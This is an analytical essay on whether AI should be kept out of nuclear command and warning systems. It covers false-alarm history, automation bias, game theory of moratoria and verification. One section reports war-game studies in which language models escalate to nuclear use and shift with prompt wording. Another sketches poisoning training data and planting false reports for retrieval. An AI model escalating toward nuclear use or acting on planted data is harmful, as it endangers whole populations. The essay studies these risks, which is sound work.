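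The result also depends heavily on how likely an attack was beforehand. In a crisis where the chance was one in a thousand, an alarm from the first sensor alone would be right about 91 per cent of the time. Nobody knows the true chance on a given day, and a neural network can contain a hidden assumption about it. If engineers trained a model on equal numbers of attacks and quiet periods, it could learn to treat attacks as common, and might give 99.99 per cent confidence to an alarm that had only a 1 per cent chance of being real.

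The same arithmetic supports the objection that a moratorium would keep out good classifiers along with bad ones. If a classifier cut false alarms tenfold without missing more attacks, the probability that a given alarm signalled a real attack would rise from 1 per cent to 9 per cent. A hundredfold cut would raise it to about 50 per cent.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) describes an error that better classification would not remove. In November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer, which then showed a Soviet attack. A realistic tape imitates all the sensor data of a real attack, so Lin thinks an AI system combining those data would almost certainly have classified the attack as real. This is a thought experiment, and the result depends on where the system gets its data. A model connected directly to the radars and satellites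 might have identified the error because they were detecting nothing.

### Petrov and the clouds

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite signalled the launch of one missile from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, and then of four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning centre near Moscow, had about ten minutes to judge whether the attack was real. He decided it was a false alarm. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) reports that he had two reasons. His briefings had taught him to expect a massive American attack, but the monitors showed only five missiles. Soviet ground radars, which would pick up missiles as they rose above the horizon, also showed nothing.

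Petrov also knew the system unusually well because he spent most of his working time improving its software. It had gone into service the previous year, before it was fully ready.

Sunlight caused the false alarm. Clouds normally scatter it in all directions, but Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* suggests that near the autumn equinox the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that the clouds acted as mirrors. The designers had chosen a low viewing angle to keep sunlight out, but in this case the angle let it in. A longer excerpt of the analysis on armscontrol.ru adds that a year later the Soviet Union apparently assigned a satellite in a different orbit as a backup, which provided a partly independent check.

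People disagree about how close the world came to war. According to the London think tank Chatham House, Petrov's report calmed a situation that could have led to a preliminary command, which would have readied the launch system for an order from the leadership. But Petrov could not launch missiles himself, and the alerts had gone to the General Staff automatically. Some specialists doubt that Soviet leaders would have fired on a satellite warning alone. The incident is stronger evidence that warning systems can fail than that a false warning would start a war.

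The Soviet system that gave the false alarm in 1983 ran on hand-written rules, so a moratorium on AI would not have prevented the error. The incident is still the best historical guide to a failure that people fear from neural networks, in which a system meets conditions its makers did not foresee. Soviet programmers could afterward rewrite the faulty code to filter out reflections. They would have had to retrain a neural network on new examples, and they could not have read the result to see what it had learned.

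Defenders of AI can answer that older software also fails in unusual conditions. In 1960 an American warning radar mistook the rising moon for a missile attack. A network trained on decades of satellite data might handle sunlit clouds better than any rule, because the data would cover many equinoxes. But the data would include no real nuclear attack, which limits what any certifier could test.

It is also unclear whether a better machine would have reasoned as Petrov did. His argument about the number of missiles came from his knowledge of American strategy, not from the sensors. Programmers could add a rule to doubt warnings of small attacks, but relying on it would be dangerous because an enemy could begin with a small strike on the leadership. Petrov was right partly because he had several reasons to doubt the warning, each weak on its own.

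### Trust in machine advice

A human check on an automated warning is of little use if the person always accepts the warning. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault of rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

Trusting automated systems too much and trusting them too little have both contributed to deadly military errors. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which failures of the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification, and a habit of leaving the system on automatic settings, contributed to three deaths. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but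 the crew rejected its output.

The two studies used the same experiment. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually got a recommendation from what they believed was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was randomly right or wrong. Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle of the range and 16 per cent for those with the most.

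In May 2025 the researchers repeated the exercise with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier exercise. On the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9 per cent of the time and civilians 9.0 per cent. These appear to be percentages of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was good. A statistical model limited to rounds where the AI was wrong predicted rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

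The study recorded both groups as rejecting correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. That figure probably exaggerates how often people distrusted the AI, because the study counted a rejection whenever someone kept their first answer, and the totals suggest that this included cases where that answer was already right.

The cadets' results somewhat support the view that military training can reduce automation bias, though Kahn and colleagues do not claim to have proved that training made the difference. The results are harder to apply to a nuclear warning centre, because an officer who receives one conclusion drawn from hundreds of sensors may have nothing to check it against, whereas participants in the easy rounds could look at the picture again. The experiment also did not test whether people miss a real event because the machine gives no alert.

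The simulated adviser was wrong about half the time, but a real warning system might be right for years. Kahn and colleagues review earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind when the automation was consistently accurate. People might therefore be least likely to question a warning model's mistake if the model had almost always been right before.

Aversion could be just as dangerous if a crew dismissed a model that correctly reported no attack. AI might also catch human failings. The Pentagon continuously checks the reliability of people who work with nuclear weapons, and Lin suggests that software could flag worrying records for a human reviewer, or use gait to help confirm the identity of someone entering a restricted area. These uses carry less risk because a person has time to correct a mistake.

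### Less time to decide

With or without AI, a president facing an intercontinental missile attack would have at most about half an hour to respond. The concern is that AI would leave less of that time for thinking. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Today, 2026), Kimball argues that AI will shorten the time for human judgment, and that an algorithm may give commanders under pressure a menu of options that leaves out more creative solutions.

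There is good evidence that AI has sped up conventional war. Kahn and colleagues describe how 20 people in an American corps, using the Maven targeting system, matched the performance of a cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days to reach them.

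Lin, like many strategists, thinks a nuclear war is much more likely to grow out of a conventional war than to start without one. These figures therefore matter even though they do not show that a president would decide on nuclear use more quickly. Rapid conventional strikes would leave leaders less time to negotiate between them. Lin imagines an AI system with authority to attack satellites that guide an enemy's conventional weapons. If those satellites also served nuclear forces, the enemy might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming, even if no country used AI in its NC3.

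Faster analysis could also give leaders more time. If a model assessed a warning in two minutes instead of eight, a president could spend the other six waiting for radar to confirm it. But officials might ask for a decision six minutes sooner. Lin argues that the risk depends on a country's whole nuclear posture. A state that fears losing its silo-based missiles has a reason to launch them on warning, before the enemy's warheads arrive. It would feel less pressure to launch early if it had no such missiles.

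More reliable communications could help as well. Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, treated a loss of contact with the high command as one sign that the leadership was dead. If AI kept messages flowing through jamming or damage, officers would be less likely to conclude wrongly that their leaders were dead, and an order to stop would be more likely to reach them. No public evidence yet shows that AI has achieved this in a nuclear network.

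### Manipulated data

An enemy could cause some errors deliberately. Computer scientists have shown many times that small changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. An enemy might similarly alter the signals a sensor receives, corrupt a model's training data, or plant false reports for a language model to retrieve. The enemy would not need to break into NC3 if warning tools drew on outside feeds, as NORAD's Pathfinder does with commercial sensors.

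A state has little to gain from convincing a nuclear-armed rival that it has launched missiles when it has not. But it might want to hide a real attack, or to blind the rival's warning system during a conventional war. The rival could mistake that blinding for the start of a nuclear war. A third party might also fake an attack to provoke two other states into fighting.

There is no publicly known case of anyone deceiving an AI model in a nuclear warning system. The 1979 tape shows that realistic false data can get into such a system by accident, and the chatbot's 2026 report about the Chinese ship shows that armed forces can begin to act on invented intelligence. People caught both mistakes in time. A hostile state would try to make such mistakes harder to catch, for example by corrupting the sources an officer would use to check.

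AI can also help defend against this by searching for network intruders or conflicting sensor readings. A pause on every neural network in NC3 would suspend these tools too, unless its drafters exempted them.

### Language models in simulated crises

A language model might influence a nuclear decision by summarising events for a leader's staff or drafting their options. Several groups have run simulations to find out what such models recommend. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, all now long out of date. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight imaginary countries, choosing among 27 actions over 14 turns. All five models escalated, often unpredictably, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

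In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one without telling the opponent.

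Claude reached tactical nuclear use or beyond in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times when the accident rule pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. None of the models chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing badly. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

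GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of them. In games with a deadline it won 75 per cent, and its typical peak of escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale where 1,000 is all-out war. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so time pressure may not explain the whole change. The result also does not show how people would behave.

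Models chose nuclear attacks much less often in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which asked them for advice one question at a time. The study gave eight models 151 scenarios in many variations, each with a fixed list of answers, and collected about 380,000 responses. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 per cent.

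The models were also inconsistent. When the researchers asked a model the same crisis question five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the questions. For 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, models also chose a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of the time) than when advising the United States (10 per cent), though Jensen and colleagues note that some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy.

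Payne's players took many turns and were trying to win, while the models in the benchmark gave a single piece of advice. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the two sets of results, and it means neither set gives a general rate at which AI recommends using nuclear weapons.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that the language in which a question was asked could change whether a model launched a nuclear strike. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country whose enemy could not retaliate, in a game where launching guaranteed victory. When the two sides were evenly matched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. In a version where its side was already winning, adding an instruction to reason in English raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent. Five of the nine models launched in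 most runs whatever the language.

This sensitivity could be used to reduce escalation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reran part of Rivera's game with a small model, Mistral-7B. Reducing the randomness of its output lowered the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Instructing it to think about de-escalation before acting lowered the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear attacks. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but ten runs per setting with one small model are weak evidence for this. Changes to a prompt can also increase escalation. In the benchmark, adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate at which DeepSeek's model chose a nuclear option by about 8 percentage points.

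Simulations cannot give the probability that AI would cause a nuclear war. The models face no consequences, and Touchent presented the launch as a move in an academic game because some models refused to answer a direct question about it. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so their results do not show whether human advisers would be more cautious. They also tested general-purpose models, which might behave differently with the instructions and documents a military headquarters would add. These results do not apply to a classifier that sorts missile tracks and gives no strategic advice.

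The experiments give officials good reason not to rely on a single answer from a language model in a crisis. A general would soon lose confidence in an adviser who recommended a nuclear threat one day and talks the next, based on the same facts, but would not notice this inconsistency in a model after asking it only once. The experiments do not show how an officer would use the model's answer, which Jensen and colleagues leave to future research.

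### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

AI could make nuclear war more likely even if no state used it in NC3. Deterrence depends on being able to strike back after an attack. States protect this ability by putting missiles on submarines and trucks, which are hard to find. Lin warns that if AI and advanced sensors could locate submarines, a rival might be more tempted to try a disarming first strike. The submarines' owner might fear such a strike even if the rival had no plan for one. It could respond by preparing to launch on warning or by giving commanders advance permission to fire, and either step would make a false alarm more dangerous.

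The speed of analysis matters as well as the quality of the sensors. In an illustrative case, a missile truck can drive at 30 kilometres an hour in any direction, analysts need an hour to find it in a satellite image, and an attacking missile needs another 30 minutes to arrive. By then the truck could be anywhere within 45 kilometres of where the image showed it, an area of about 6,400 square kilometres. If AI finds the truck in five minutes, the distance falls to 17.5 kilometres and the area to about 960 square kilometres. That area is nearly seven times smaller, but still far too large for one warhead to cover. Removing the rest of the delay would require a missile that could receive new directions in flight.

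An attacker would also have to destroy almost all of its enemy's nuclear weapons. With an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each of ten launchers, it would have only a 35 per cent chance of destroying all ten. Those odds should discourage any sensible leader from attacking. But a new way of detecting submarines might expose a country's whole fleet at once, and that country would not know whether its rival had found such a method.

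There is no public evidence that any country can do this, and Lin presents it only as a possibility. AI may also help the side that is hiding, for instance by choosing safer routes or making decoys more convincing. Better tracking could also help states count each other's launchers under a treaty, or reassure a government that a rival's mobile missiles were still at their bases.

Saltini's proposed moratoria would not cover tracking software, because it would belong to navies and intelligence agencies, outside NC3. Extending a pause to this software would be difficult because the same sonar analysis also finds attack submarines and the same image software also finds conventional missile launchers, and armed forces want to destroy both in any war.

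## Whether rivals would keep to a pause

A moratorium would reduce the danger from AI errors only while states kept to it. Its supporters want agreement soon, before armed forces depend on the technology. Sceptics expect a rival to carry on in secret or use the time to catch up. Earlier pauses provide some evidence for both sides.

### The case for acting early

Suppose a state has built a neural network that classifies missile tracks but has not connected it to its warning system. If the state promised to give up the network at this stage, it would lose the money already spent. Ten years after connection, the crews would have trained on nothing else, the contractor would have stopped supporting the old software, and commanders would have moved the analysts whose work the network took over. Keeping the same promise then would leave the state with a worse warning system than it had at the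 start, and many people in the armed forces and industry would have a reason to oppose the promise.

History gives this argument some support. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a review of arms control since ancient times by the Washington think tank CNAS, cites the legal scholar Sean Watts, who found that weapons tend to be harder to regulate once states have built them into their operations. CNAS concludes that military value matters most. States have mostly given up weapons that were not very effective, although the limits on chemical weapons are a partial exception.

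Early limits are hard to agree on because governments do not yet know what they would be giving up. In *Controlling Tomorrow*, Canfil studied agreements since 1850 that restricted technologies in advance, including weather weapons and systems for launching missiles from the deep sea. Canfil argues that such limits appeal only to unusually far-sighted states that expect to lose their early lead. A government confident of staying ahead in AI would therefore see little reason to stop. A government that was behind would want the leader to stop, but the leader would know that its rival wanted a chance to catch up.

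There is also disagreement about how much time is left to negotiate. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, warn that AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states can write rules. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, replied in November 2026 that the speed at which armed forces can absorb AI matters more. It argued that because they are slow, an agreement reached now would cover capabilities that will stay in flux for years. This is convincing for a warning system that has to pass years of military testing, but less so for a chatbot that an analyst can open on an office computer, as the false report about the Chinese ship showed.

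An early limit might also turn out to be the wrong one. *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), a Texas National Security Review interview with the political scientist Michael Horowitz, starts from his argument that two competing views of AI and nuclear stability may both be right, at different points in the technology's development. If so, a pause would need regular reviews so that states did not keep banning a tool after it had become safer than what it would replace.

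### Losing ground and losing knowledge

A state that kept to the pause while its rival cheated could be at a disadvantage in a crisis. How much this would matter depends on the software. A rival's better missile-warning classifier would do the state little harm and might even protect it, since the rival would be less likely to retaliate over a false alarm. Software that found the state's submarines would be a direct threat. Fear of falling behind is therefore a much better reason to refuse limits on tracking and targeting software than on warning software, although military leaders may not draw this distinction when they hear that a rival has better AI.

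The other common objection is that a pause would stop the research needed to make AI safe or to verify that a system doesn't use it. Some of this research is already going on. In a statement reported by UK Defence Journal, Lord Coaker, a British defence minister, gave no details of specific projects but confirmed that work is under way to understand and reduce the risks of AI in sensitive applications. A ban on all military AI research related to nuclear command would presumably end this work.

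Saltini's proposals avoid this by pausing only integration, so engineers could go on attacking models with manipulated data and developing ways to inspect them. But an exemption for defensive testing opens a loophole. To see how a warning model behaves under real conditions, engineers would want to run it on live data in a replica of the warning centre, with experienced officers at the screens. These tests would leave the state with a working system and a trained crew, so it might need only an afternoon to abandon the pause and put the system into service.

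Drafters could narrow the testing loophole by allowing tests only on recorded data, at declared sites, and with staff who do not also serve in warning centres. Each condition would make the tests less realistic, so states would have to choose between learning more about the models and staying further from deployment. They would probably choose differently for a maintenance program than for a launch-warning one.

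Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, makes a similar complaint about the halt in nuclear testing. According to Townhall's *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear* (2026), Luckey told a conference in November that the old tests also exposed radios, vehicles and hospital equipment to nuclear effects, and that nobody now knows how those effects would damage modern electronics. Luckey sells military electronics and has an interest in the answer, and laboratories can produce strong electromagnetic pulses without a nuclear explosion. Still, the general point is fair, because a ban on an activity also cuts off the defensive knowledge gained from it unless someone finds another way to get it.

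### Cheating in a repeated game

Game theory offers a simple way to think about when states would keep to a pause. In this illustration, two states decide each year whether to comply. Each gets 3 points if both comply and 1 if neither does. A state that cheats alone gets 5, and its rival gets 0. The numbers are invented to show how a government might rank the outcomes. If the states faced this choice only once, each would do better by cheating, whatever the other did.

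Repetition gives them a reason not to. Suppose each state keeps to the pause until it discovers that the other has cheated, and then abandons it for good. Let δ be the weight a government gives to next year compared with this year, between 0 and 1, and let m be the number of years before its rival detects cheating. Keeping to the pause is worth:

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − δ)

Cheating brings 5 a year for m years and 1 a year from then on, which is worth:

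(5 − 4δ^m) ÷ (1 − δ)

Restraint is the better choice if 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ^m, which simplifies to δ^m ≥ 0.5. This requires a δ of at least 0.50 if detection takes one year and at least about 0.79 if it takes three.

A government with a δ of 0.7 falls between the two. Restraint is worth 10 to it. Cheating is worth 7.3 if its rival finds out after one year, so the government keeps its promise. If the rival takes three years to find out, cheating is worth 12.1 and the government cheats. The government is equally hostile and patient in both cases, and its decision changes only because the monitoring is worse in the second.

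The temptation matters as well. If cheating alone paid 9 instead of 5, the condition would become δ^m ≥ 0.75.

| Years before detection | Lowest δ at which restraint holds, if cheating alone pays 5 | If cheating alone pays 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

Inspectors probably wouldn't find cheating after a predictable number of years. If they had the same chance q of finding it each year, restraint would hold when a government's discount factor δ ≥ 1 ÷ (1 + q). A one-in-three chance gives a threshold of 0.75, and a one-in-ten chance gives 0.91. So inspections that usually miss a hidden model can still deter a patient government if they continue for many years.

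The game leaves out false accusations, among other things, but a real inspector might mistake permitted software for a neural network. If there were a 5 per cent chance each year of a mistaken accusation, and every accusation ended the pause, the pause would have only about a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years even if nobody cheated. States would therefore want a way to investigate and settle complaints before abandoning the pause, though a slow procedure would give a real cheat more time.

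The game also has only two players, but a real state might leave the pause because of a third party's behaviour. Payoffs would change as AI improved. A single advantage at the start of a war could matter more than all the later years of lost cooperation, in which case the threat of ending the pause would deter nobody. The game also assumes that both governments prefer mutual restraint to mutual use. A government that thought AI made its own warning system safer might not share that preference, and better detection would then give it no reason to keep to the pause.

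### The test moratorium of 1958–61

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958, while they negotiated in Geneva over a permanent ban. The pause covered explosions but not designing weapons or preparing to test them. That summer, scientists from both blocs had outlined a monitoring network of about 170 land stations, but the governments never built it, so each relied on its own seismographs and on aircraft that collected radioactive dust.

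At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume nuclear testing, but it did not yet do so. France, which had never joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961, amid the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would test again. It began on 1 September and carried out dozens of tests that autumn, including the largest explosion ever made. The United States responded with an underground test within two weeks, but was not ready to resume testing in the atmosphere until the following April.

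The Americans had missed the preparations for the explosions, which the pause did not forbid, though they easily detected the explosions themselves. A moratorium on integrating AI would leave the same gap if a state could finish and rehearse a system before announcing its withdrawal. Software would also need no test site or drilling crews that might reveal the state's plan.

It was also unclear what the pause covered. A 1987 Los Alamos report describes experiments the laboratory conducted during the moratorium in which nuclear reactions released less energy than a pound of TNT. The US government did not count them as tests.

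### Nuclear testing since the 1990s

The present halt in nuclear testing has lasted much longer. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992, and Britain, France and China had also stopped by the time the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) opened for signature in 1996. Lendon (2026), in *Good news*, counts 2,055 tests since 1945. Fewer than a dozen have taken place since the treaty opened. North Korea conducted six of them, including the most recent, on 3 September 2017. In January 2026 the world passed its previous record for time without a test, which ran from Pakistan's last test in 1998 to North Korea's first in 2006.

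The test ban treaty is not in force. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that 179 states are parties, but it lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it needs to take effect, including those of the United States, China, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The halt in nuclear testing therefore depends on voluntary national moratoria.

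Nuclear testing is monitored much better now than during the pause of 1958. Robert Floyd, who heads the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in November 2026 that more than 90 per cent of a planned network of 337 stations and laboratories is ready. The network detects vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the air and sea, and traces of radioactive material. Russia hosts 32 of the sites and still sends their data to Vienna. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, were rehearsing an on-site inspection in Namibia at the time, but the organisation cannot conduct a real one until the treaty enters into force.

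Self-interest has also helped sustain the halt in nuclear testing, because a halt favors the country that already has the most test data. By Lendon's count, the United States has carried out 1,030 tests and China 45. Experts quoted in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed that if the United States resumed full testing, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. A pause on integrating AI would not protect the leading country in this way, because everyone's research would continue, much of it in commercial laboratories.

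US and Russian commitments not to test nuclear weapons have weakened. In October 2025 President Trump said the United States would test "on an equal basis" with Russia and China, which he accused of testing in secret. Both countries deny the accusation. A week later Vladimir Putin ordered preparations for Russian tests. AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) quotes Russia's deputy foreign minister as saying that Russia would resume testing only if the United States did so first. Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare* reports that in November 2026 the Russian envoy Mikhail Ulyanov urged states to respect their moratoria strictly but called it too optimistic to rule out new tests. By then neither the United States nor Russia had carried out its threat to test.

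The accusation against China shows how monitoring can fail to settle an argument. Early in 2026 the United States alleged that China had conducted a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026), a speech by Kimball, describes the international data on the seismic event as inconclusive. The monitoring network can reliably detect larger explosions, but a very small one might escape it or look like a chemical blast or an earthquake. A state can also muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports an American experiment with ordinary explosives intended to make such tests easier to detect.

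More than five years passed between the alleged cheating and the public accusation, and other states still could not tell whether the accusation was true. The United States threatened to respond anyway. Kimball wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary technical measures at their former test sites while the treaty remains out of force. States quarrel like this about explosions even though explosions shake the ground, so they would probably quarrel more about software.

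### Anti-satellite tests

In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles. Five months earlier, Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites with such a missile, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. Dozens of countries later made the same promise, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it in December 2022. China and Russia did not join. The pledge does not limit building or deploying these missiles, test shots that deliberately miss, or attacks on satellites with jamming or lasers.

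Countries can monitor a pause on tests that destroy satellites without inspectors, since many have radars and telescopes that can see the debris. Self-interest also favours restraint, because the debris endangers everyone's satellites, including those of the state that fired. No state had broken the pause by November 2024, when Simon Cleobury reviewed several moratoria in a commentary for RSIS. Cleobury thought that no country opposed the idea in principle, but that some did not want to support an American initiative. The pledge's own effect is hard to judge, since these tests were already rare and the states most likely to conduct one have not signed up.

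Cleobury's example of a pause on producing nuclear material for weapons is closer to the problem of AI. France, Russia, Britain and the United States have each declared one, but it is hard for outsiders to know whether production has stopped. China and Pakistan have not followed their example by negotiating a treaty. Cleobury still sees value in moratoria, because breaking one does a state more political damage the longer states have observed it. The norm against nuclear testing supports this view, but it developed around an act that other states could usually detect.

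### Using automation to make threats

A state might break a pause openly to show its enemies that a machine could launch its weapons. Nuclear threats against another nuclear-armed state are hard to believe, since carrying them out would invite destruction. A leader who handed the decision to a computer could not back down as easily. The economist Thomas Schelling compared this kind of commitment to a driver throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken.

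Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested the idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO answered with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, Putin would decide whether to carry out the threat, while in the other, an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

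In the first experiment, in September 2023, 800 members of the public each read one version. On average, those who read about the automated system put the chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crossed the line 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read about the human-controlled threat. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing it (20 per cent, compared with 10.9 per cent). Automation raised the perceived risk of accidental nuclear use by more than 13 points. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, it did not significantly raise support for military spending.

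A repeat of the experiment in February 2024, with about 1,060 people, left out the sentences that stressed whether Putin or a computer had the final say. Participants again found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

The third experiment, in October 2024, involved 117 members of Parliament, who read both versions in random order. They were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Yet they did not find the automated threat significantly more believable, and put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both cases. They also saw no significant difference in the risk of an accident. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have thought it easier to justify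 backing down.

The experiments give modest evidence that automated threats could work, but the results for politicians give mixed support to the mechanism proposed to explain them. All the participants were British, and their survey answers had no real consequences. The researchers also removed the main practical difficulty, which is proving that the system is real and switched on, by telling participants that it was. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), a later article on the findings, points out that a state would be unlikely to share its source code to prove this, and could bluff.

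A state could secretly comply with a moratorium while bluffing that its launch system used AI, and so gain some of the benefit of automation. Inspections that could show the system contained no AI would remove that benefit, so other states would have a reason to want them and the bluffing state would have a reason to refuse.

### The argument for an American dead hand

A few strategists want automation for defence. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States may need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" (quoted in Schwartz and Horowitz 2025, *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of the survey paper). They reasoned that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave ever less time to respond, so an enemy might hope to destroy the president and the command network before anyone could order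 retaliation. If retaliation were automatic, they argued, the enemy would have nothing to gain from trying.

Their premise about time is sound, and it also worries supporters of a pause. But if the United States accepted their conclusion, it could not join any moratorium covering launch, and Russia and China would have a reason to build similar systems. Their argument also requires the enemy to believe that the system works and its owner to believe that it will never launch by mistake.

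Schwartz and Horowitz warn that such a system would share the weaknesses of any AI warning model and could also reflect its makers' fears. In the early 1980s, a Soviet computer program called VRYAN assessed the risk of an American first strike using selective data that tended to confirm Soviet officials' suspicions, which contributed to a war scare in 1983. They add that an enemy could hack the system. In war games run by other researchers, many players who had a way into their opponent's nuclear command network chose to use it.

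Submarines at sea are a less dangerous way to make retaliation certain. They can survive an attack on the capital, so a president or successor does not have to respond within minutes. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend strengthening such forces, which would also reduce the leverage of a rival's automated threats. Kimball, in Arms Control Today, argues that states should move away from plans that call for prompt retaliation. Lowther and McGiffin could answer that surviving submarines are useless if no order reaches them, but that is a reason to build sturdier communications and establish a clear line of succession before considering whether to remove people from the decision.

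Schwartz and Horowitz also favour a binding international ban on automated launch, written into each country's own law. They expect compliance to be extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to verify, but think a public commitment would still give countries more to lose by breaking it.

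## Why the absence of AI is hard to prove

To verify a moratorium on AI, an inspector would have to show that a large and mostly secret network of computers contains no prohibited AI, which could be a file the size of a digital photograph. An inspector verifying a limit on missiles, by contrast, compares a declared number with objects on the ground.

Two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and SS-25, looked identical from outside but gave off different patterns of neutrons, so inspectors could tell the banned one from the permitted one. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, use this example to argue that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat. They know of no equivalent measurement for AI that would convince every expert, let alone a rival government.

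### Obstacles to a search

A neural network has no external signature, so a warning centre that used one would have the same antennas, cables and screens as one running on hand-written rules. David Sully, who once worked for the test ban organisation in Vienna and now runs an AI company in London, told a UN conference in 2025 that AI-guided weapons lack the forensic traces of nuclear ones. *AI's 'Oppenheimer moment'* (Maigné, 2025) quotes him as calling international enforcement "the bit nobody wants to address".

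Inspectors could not rely on looking for special hardware, because ordinary chips can run a small model. Suppose a missile-track classifier contains one million learned numbers, each taking up four bytes. It would fill four megabytes, and an office computer could do the few million arithmetic operations needed for one answer in a fraction of a second. The most capable language models need racks of specialised processors and are much harder to hide, but some of the models people worry about most in missile warning could be small.

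Copying a model is quick and leaves the original in place. A government can prove it has eliminated a missile by destroying it in front of witnesses, but if it deletes a model this way, another copy may remain on a memory card. A unit could also remove a four-megabyte file while inspectors were entering the site and restore it later.

An AI model used by a warning centre may run at another site. The warning centre could send its radar data to a distant data centre and receive a single number, the estimated likelihood of an attack. Inspectors who searched every machine in the warning centre would find no neural network. They would have to trace each incoming data line to its source, which might be a contractor's premises or a site in another country.

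Inspectors would also have to know which systems exist. NC3 is secret nearly everywhere, and a state that wanted to cheat would leave the offending system off the list it gives inspectors. A treaty can give governments the right to demand searches of undeclared sites, but they may not use it. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows such "challenge inspections", yet no one has carried one out, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Nuclear command posts are more sensitive than chemical plants, so a similar right would be harder to negotiate for them.

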